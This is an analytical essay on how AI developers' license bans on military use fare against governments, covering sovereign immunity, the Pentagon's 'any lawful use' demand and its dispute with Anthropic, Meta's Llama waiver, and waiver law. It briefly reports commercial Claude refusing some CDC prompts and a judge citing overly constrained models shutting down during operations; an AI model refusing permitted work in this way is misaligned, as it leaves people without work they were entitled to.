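Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a foreign state is immune from suit in American courts unless an exception applies. The main exception covers commercial activity, and courts decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at what the state did rather than why. In Republic of Argentina v. Weltover (1992), the Supreme Court held that issuing bonds was commercial because private companies do it too. In Saudi Arabia v. Nelson (1993), it held that detaining and beating a man was not commercial because only a state can exercise police power.

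A licensor could argue that downloading a model and accepting its license is commercial activity, since any company might do it. The foreign government would reply that the real complaint is about espionage or war. A licensor that won this argument would still have to connect the activity to the United States, and American copyright law mostly does not apply to copying abroad. Even if the licensor won the case, the Act would protect the foreign state's military property from seizure. The law alone therefore made it unlikely that Meta could collect anything from the Chinese army over ChatBIT.

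A licensor could instead sue a government in that government's own courts, but the rules vary by country. Under Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947, for example, the government can be liable for infringing copyright, but courts cannot issue an injunction against it in ordinary civil cases.

US states are immune from most copyright claims for damages. In Allen v. Cooper (2020), a filmmaker sued North Carolina for publishing his footage of a shipwreck without permission, and the Supreme Court held that Congress had not validly removed the states' immunity. The immunity covers state police but not city or county police, which matters for license terms that ban surveillance. A court can still sometimes order a state official to stop violating federal law, which makes a state slightly easier to stop than the Pentagon.

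### Purchasing rules that override a vendor's terms

When the US government buys software, its purchasing rules take precedence over the vendor's terms. Federal regulations have long required agencies to accept a company's usual commercial license only to the extent that it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. A standard clause also cancels any term that would make the government cover a vendor's losses without limit, because officials can't promise money that Congress has not approved.

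The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, went further in 2018 with a standard clause on commercial license terms that stops a vendor from cutting the government off over an alleged breach. The vendor must keep performing while it pursues a claim. A provider that sold a hosted model on those terms would lose its power to close the government's account.

In 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began rejecting use restrictions altogether. On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. The department would then decide how to use a model within the law, and the vendor could not forbid particular uses.

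Under the order, a contractor that builds on Llama must promise the Pentagon a product for any lawful use, but Llama's license forbids military use. Without a waiver from Meta, the contractor would be selling a right it does not have. A waiver with vague limits may not be enough either.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic would not accept "any lawful use", and the dispute became public in early 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's policy for these customers was looser than its commercial one. It permitted, for instance, offensive cyber operations, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

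In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions before Claude could go on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The department held that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions.

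Anthropic had offered exceptions. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, the company said in December 2025 that the department could call to request one in real time. Michael treated the offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Meta's waiver avoided this problem because officials did not have to call the company for permission.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

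Two courts have since disagreed about the designation. The California court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation violated the statute Hegseth had relied on. It accepted that the department could choose another vendor. But the government had also designated Anthropic under a second law. The federal appeals court in Washington reviews designations under that law, and on September 25 it upheld this one by two votes to one. It found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

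Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what could get them labeled a risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would.

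### What Anthropic could withhold

Anthropic could not switch off Claude for military users, just as Meta could not switch off Llama. Claude Gov ran on systems belonging to the department or its contractors, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was there. Anthropic also could not see the military's prompts. The court described the use limits as "a purely contractual limit".

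| What the developer can do | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Downloaded Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor use | Yes | No | No |
| Block a forbidden request as it happens | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse one customer the next model | Yes | Yes | Not if it publishes the weights |

The difference between the first two columns affected another agency in 2025, when commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency needed help from Anthropic and its partners to complete the work, which a ban in a license would not have interrupted.

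Anthropic's main leverage over the Pentagon was the power to withhold its next model. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, so the Pentagon needed new versions to keep up, and it needed Anthropic's agreement to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Meta can't withhold the next Llama from the Pentagon if it publishes the weights for everyone to download.

The government's behavior suggests this leverage was real. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, while the ban was in force, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

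But Anthropic's leverage only delayed the department's switch to other suppliers. On September 11, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, according to Michael, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, slightly later than the 180 days the department had allowed in March. He also said users of Maven, a military data system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. He had a strong incentive to say so, but the department had in any case found suppliers that would accept its terms.

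Anthropic kept its model out of future work involving the two forbidden uses, but it could not stop the Pentagon from doing that work with another model, much as the Chinese military shifted from Llama to DeepSeek. Anthropic also risked far more than a licensor of open weights would, because it had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million and the government could threaten its other business. Meta gave Llama away, so the Pentagon had less to take from it and less reason to pressure it.

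### Why contractors wanted permission anyway

It is not obvious why anyone wanted a waiver if the US government could have used Llama without one. Neither Meta nor the agencies have published the requests that led to the waiver, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

Legal caution is probably the main reason to ask for an exemption, especially for contractors. Section 1498 protects a company only while it works for the US government with the government's consent. Lockheed Martin uses Llama in training and simulation work for international pilots as well as American ones, and the statute might not cover the foreign part. A contractor may also use the same code in commercial products, which the statute doesn't protect. Like IBM's lawyers when they wrote to Crockford, a contractor loses almost nothing by asking.

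Government lawyers also had reasons for caution. An agency can be sued even if it can't be stopped from using a model, and an official who knowingly ignores a license may have to explain that to an inspector or a congressional committee.

Contractors also depend on Meta and its partners for more than the model weights. Amazon and Microsoft host Llama on secure government clouds, and both have a commercial relationship with Meta that they would not want to damage for one customer. Meta worked directly with the Army on its repair project. The Pentagon could have used the model without permission, but it would have had to do so without help from Meta's engineers.

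Permission also helped the reputations of both Meta and its partners. A startup selling to special operations forces would rather appear on Meta's list of partners than in a news story about breaking Meta's rules. Meta could present itself as patriotic in the same week that people were asking how Chinese military researchers had obtained its model.

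## What selective exemptions do to credibility

When a licensor exempts one party from a ban, everyone else has reason to ask whether the ban still applies to them. The exemption can affect the licensor's legal credibility (its ability to enforce the ban against others), its strategic credibility (how much others expect it to enforce the ban), and its moral credibility (how much people believe the ban rests on a principle). Meta's waiver for the US military and its allies probably did little to weaken Meta's legal ability to enforce its ban on military use, but it made the ban much harder to defend on ethical grounds.

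### Why an exemption rarely frees anyone else

In law, a waiver is the deliberate surrender of a known right, and it normally helps only the party that receives it. A copyright owner can let one publisher print a novel and still sue another for printing it. Likewise, when Crockford exempted IBM from his license's ban on using the software for evil, the exemption did not cover Debian.

The publisher of *The Joy of Trek*, a guide for people in relationships with Star Trek fans, tried to get around this rule when Paramount, which owns Star Trek, sued over the book. The publisher argued that Paramount had not sued over similar books. It was relying on estoppel, which stops people from enforcing a right after they have led someone to believe they won't. In a copyright case, the defendant has to show that the owner knew about the infringement and acted as if it were allowed, and that the defendant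 didn't know the true facts and was harmed by relying on the owner's conduct.

In *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Pub. Group* (1998), the publisher could not meet this test because Paramount had complained about a month after discovering the book. The publisher asked to rely on Paramount's treatment of other publishers instead, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused, calling the idea "estoppel by transitivity". It held that Paramount could sue whomever it liked, even if it sued a small publisher and left the large ones alone. The court also rejected the argument that Paramount had partly abandoned its rights. Paramount estimated that it had brought more than a hundred actions over Star Trek since 1994.

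The Supreme Court took a similar view in Petrella v. MGM (2014). The Court said in its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, that copyright owners need not challenge every infringement and may wait to see whether a lawsuit is worth the cost. But owners who wait can normally recover damages only for the three years before they sue, and in extreme cases may lose part of the injunction. The Court gave the example of plaintiffs who knew a developer was using their design but sued only after it had built more than 168 homes, and could not have the homes demolished. A licensor that knowingly lets a company build a product on its model without objecting runs a similar risk.

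Public praise doesn't usually amount to a waiver either. In 2007, the chief executive of Sun, which then owned the Java programming platform, congratulated Google in a blog post. Oracle later bought Sun and sued Google for copying parts of Java. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2012), Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Oracle on waiver and implied license. He held that Sun's congratulations were not "a clear indication" that it meant to give up its rights in the whole platform, Courthouse News reported. Google won most of the case on other grounds, and the court did not decide the estoppel defense. By Alsup's reasoning, Moonshot's congratulations to Cursor would not free other companies from having to display Kimi's name.

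In *Hayden v. Chalfant Press, Inc* (1959), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California acknowledged that failing to sue one party does not ordinarily create estoppel, which would bar a claim against another, but it made an exception. Hayden knew that the Automobile Club was printing maps he considered his. The club distributed half a million of them under its own copyright notice, and Hayden did nothing for more than nineteen years. He then sued people who had copied the club's version. A licensor therefore has reason to worry if an exempted contractor publishes a modified model without the original terms and others start building on that copy.

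Users at the edge of an exemption have the best estoppel argument. A small subcontractor could argue that Meta's announcement about "private sector partners" led it to believe it had permission and to spend money on that basis. Unlike the Star Trek publisher, it would be relying on what the licensor said to companies like itself. A vague waiver therefore weakens the licensor's legal position more than a generous one with clear limits.

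Many contracts include an anti-waiver clause, under which a party keeps a right even if it fails to enforce it and can waive the right only in writing. The clause helps a licensor that has let violations pass, but it doesn't narrow a waiver the licensor has granted. Some American courts also let a defendant argue that the licensor waived the clause itself through years of contrary behavior.

An exemption could still weaken the licensor's case for an injunction, because the licensor usually has to show that money would not repair the harm. After permitting military use for free in ten countries, Meta would struggle to argue that military use in itself causes that kind of harm. It would have to explain why use by the particular army or company it was suing was harmful.

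### When a waiver changes a user's decision

A licensor can keep every legal right and still lose compliance if users stop expecting it to act. Suppose a firm would gain $1 million from a forbidden use and lose $10 million if the licensor enforced the ban, and the chance of detection is 30%. If the firm puts the chance of enforcement at 50%, its expected cost is

*0.3 × 0.5 × $10 million = $1.5 million*

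This expected cost exceeds the $1 million gain, so the firm obeys. If a waiver for someone else persuades the firm that the chance of enforcement is only 20%, the expected cost falls to $600,000 and the firm breaks the ban. A fall from 50% to 40% would not change the firm's decision, because the expected cost only drops below the gain when the expected chance of enforcement is less than a third (0.3 × ⅓ × $10 million = $1 million).

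The same fall in expectations has no effect on users with much less or much more to lose. In this table, all three users would gain $1 million:

| User | Loss if enforced | Expected cost at 50% | Expected cost at 20% | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign army | $10,000 | $1,500 | $600 | Breaks the ban both times |
| Mid-sized firm | $10 million | $1.5 million | $600,000 | Obeys, then breaks the ban |
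| Large defense contractor | $100 million | $15 million | $6 million | Obeys both times |

With these numbers, the waiver changes the decision only for users who would lose between about $6.7 million and $16.7 million. The foreign army would disobey with or without the waiver, and the contractor would obey unless it thought the chance of enforcement was below about 3%.

A waiver also may not lower expectations of enforcement at all. A written waiver implies that the recipient needed permission, so a cautious lawyer might take the ban more seriously after reading it. Ignoring a known violation does not imply this. Meta's apparent inaction over ChatBIT gave users a better reason to doubt enforcement than its waiver did, though a firm in Texas might reasonably expect Meta to treat it differently from a military academy in Beijing.

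The 50% starting point is also generous, given the lack of lawsuits by developers. Henderson and Lemley don't think cost explains this, because some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world and lawyers might take the worst cases for free. If the mid-sized firm puts the chance of enforcement at 5%, its expected cost is $150,000, and it breaks the ban whether or not someone else gets a waiver. An exemption can damage a reputation for enforcement only if the licensor has one, and so far no developer of open-weight models has much of a reputation for enforcing its bans on harmful uses.

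### How one exception leads to another

Granting one government a waiver also affects the next government that wants one. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, argued in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* that people can gain by giving up their freedom to choose. For example, a seller who cannot lower the price is in a stronger position than one who would prefer not to.

By that logic, a licensor that can grant a waiver by email is in a weak position to refuse one, because governments know it could agree. A developer that removed a subject from its training data can truthfully reply that a waiver would not restore the missing knowledge. Built-in limits are harder to waive, which also protects the developer from pressure to do so.

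Schelling also observed that a negotiator who makes a concession needs an obvious place to stop, or the other side will expect more. The Five Eyes alliance was an obvious place for Meta to stop because its membership is fixed. The longer list from 2025 has no such clear limit, and a friendly government that isn't on it can fairly ask why it was left out.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why deciding each case on its merits can turn out badly. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defenses. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is the best choice left. People who foresee this build anyway, and the government ends up paying for defenses that a binding rule would have made unnecessary.

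A contractor can pressure a licensor into granting an exemption by building a military product first and asking for permission afterward. By then, a refusal would waste the contractor's work and annoy the government that ordered it. If contractors expect the licensor to give in, they have no reason to wait for an answer. A provider of a hosted model can refuse access until it has decided, but anyone can start work on an open-weight model the day it comes out.

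Anthropic's terms for government customers loosened in steps. In June 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the company planned to let customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with a human involved. By January 2026, the government policy permitted offensive cyber operations, and the Pentagon was demanding an end to all remaining limits.

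This fits the theory, but there are other explanations. Axios's source said Anthropic was widening the exceptions because models had become more capable and reliable. The Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts, including those with companies that had never made an exception, so Anthropic might have faced the same demand even if it had conceded nothing. Anthropic also eventually stopped making concessions.

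### Whether the ban still rests on a principle

A ban in a license is partly a public statement about what the developer cares about, and a statement is more convincing when it is hard to fake. The economist Michael Spence made this point about education in 1973. An employer can learn something about a worker's ability from a degree, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to get one.

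A developer gives up almost nothing by adding a military ban to a license, so it might do so for good publicity rather than because it strongly objects to war. Turning away a customer says more about its motives. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the Pentagon's response to its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That is strong evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, though not that its limits were wise. Other developers may also have learned to avoid making such promises.

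Meta waived its ban for governments that wanted the model, and critics took this as a sign that the ban had meant little. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the waiver as a case in which ethical principles "appear to have been ignored".

The critics' strongest argument is that an ethical objection to military use would not justify exempting American and allied forces. Meta prohibited military use without saying whose military. It may have done so because language models make too many mistakes to use in war, or because it objected to helping anyone kill people, but those reasons apply equally to American, allied and Chinese forces. The exemption makes sense only if Meta's reason was that some governments can't be trusted with the technology, which would make the ban a political judgment about governments rather than an ethical rule about war.

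A political judgment can still be principled, since an army that answers to independent courts and an elected parliament is arguably safer to help than one that answers to neither. But Meta set no such standard. Its list follows American alliances, and it promised to consult the US government about additions.

Anthropic's remaining bans are easier to connect to the company's reasons. If Claude is too unreliable for autonomous killing, that is true whoever uses it. The surveillance ban is harder to justify this way because it protects only Americans. Anthropic calls domestic mass surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, but Germans have as good a claim to those rights as Americans do.

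Defenders of exemptions answer that a ban without them restricts only those who comply. On this view, Meta's ban did nothing to stop ChatBIT, but it put the armies Meta would most want to help at a disadvantage.

If that is right, the ban must have constrained somebody. The waiver is some evidence that it did, but Meta may have offered it for its own reasons. There is more evidence about Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, citing Semafor, reports that the company's limits on surveillance had been a real problem for the FBI, the Secret Service and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

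The Pentagon's behavior supports the same conclusion. Anthropic could neither see nor block what the military did with Claude Gov, so officials could have quietly ignored the usage terms, but they insisted on removing them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes Hegseth's January memo, which required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

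Hegseth may have objected mainly to a vendor setting any limits, whether or not those limits had interfered with anyone's work. Some of the government's concerns were also about the software itself, and waiving license terms would not stop a model from refusing to answer. In the September ruling for the Pentagon, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

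The defenders are therefore probably right that these bans mostly constrain the law-abiding. Whether that justifies an exemption depends on what the ban was for. If Meta wanted to keep its models away from hostile armies, constraining friendly ones had only drawbacks. If it wanted to keep them out of war as far as it could, the armies that obeyed were the only ones it could influence, and exempting them gave up nearly everything the ban had achieved. Meta never said which it wanted, so both sides can claim that the waiver proves them right.

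### Designing a waiver

A licensor that wants to make exceptions can limit the damage by how it writes them. It can fix the criteria before anyone asks, publish the exemption, list the permitted uses, set an expiry date and require reports. The following exemptions differ a good deal on these points:

| Exemption | Criteria | Published | Limits | Expiry | Reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
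| US permission for 56-bit encryption exports (1996) | Plan for key recovery | Full rule | Key length | Two years | Progress check every six months |
| Anthropic's exceptions (2024) | "Carefully selected" agencies | Summary | Foreign intelligence analysis | None stated | Promise of regular evaluation |
| Anthropic's current clause | Anthropic's judgment | General clause | Set in each contract | None stated | None stated |
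| Meta's waiver for Llama | None stated | Announcements | No list of permitted uses | None stated | None stated |

Although the encryption permission was the most carefully designed of the four, the government dropped the permission's main requirement after two years because the underlying policy was failing. Good drafting can't make a bad rule work, though it can make an exemption clearer and fairer.

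Published criteria matter most when the next government asks for an exemption. If Meta had announced that it would exempt any army subject to civilian courts and independent inspection, it could refuse a government by pointing to the rule. It could also have answered the charge that it favored US allies. The diplomatic drawback is that a company with published criteria may have to tell an allied government that it doesn't meet them.

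Anthropic's *Usage Policy* uses both eligibility criteria and company discretion. The criteria apply to verification programs through which security researchers and biologists can seek looser safeguards. For governments, Anthropic may write special contracts if the restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment." This discretion gives the company more room to negotiate, but a government that wants more can only dispute Anthropic's judgment.

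A secret exemption can't lower other users' expectations of enforcement unless it leaks. But once people know that a developer makes private deals, they may suspect more of them than exist. Klyman found that developers rarely explain how they enforce their policies, and that it was unclear how far their contracts with cloud companies and other distributors changed the terms. If developers published at least the name of each exempted agency and the bans that still apply to it, outsiders could check their claims without learning military secrets.

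Limits on use preserve more of the principle than a blanket exemption for a friendly army, because the developer can explain why it allows maintenance manuals but not targeting. Such limits can work in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the department had not originally seen Anthropic's restrictions as a security risk. While the restrictions were in force, the department's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The arrangement broke down when the department changed its policy on vendor limits.

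When an exemption expires, the government has to ask again, and the licensor can refuse without accusing anyone of misconduct. For a hosted model, the licensor can let access lapse. An expired waiver for Llama would not stop a government from using the files, but contractors' lawyers would notice the date. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions partly substituted for an expiry date by covering only models below a certain level of risk under the company's safety policy, so more dangerous models needed a new decision.

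A licensor can't detect how downloaded weights are used, so it has to rely on reporting. A defense ministry won't tell a software company about classified operations, but it could report to an inspector general or a parliamentary committee, which could confirm publicly that the ministry had stayed within the limits. The licensor would have to trust an overseer that belongs to the same government, but that is still better than Meta's announcements, which set no reporting requirement.

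The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule leaves little room for detailed waivers in the United States. A waiver that permits logistics but forbids targeting would conflict with the rule, so a developer would have to drop its restrictions or lose the sale to the department. Detailed waivers are more realistic for the other governments on Meta's list, if they are willing to accept limits that the US military has refused.
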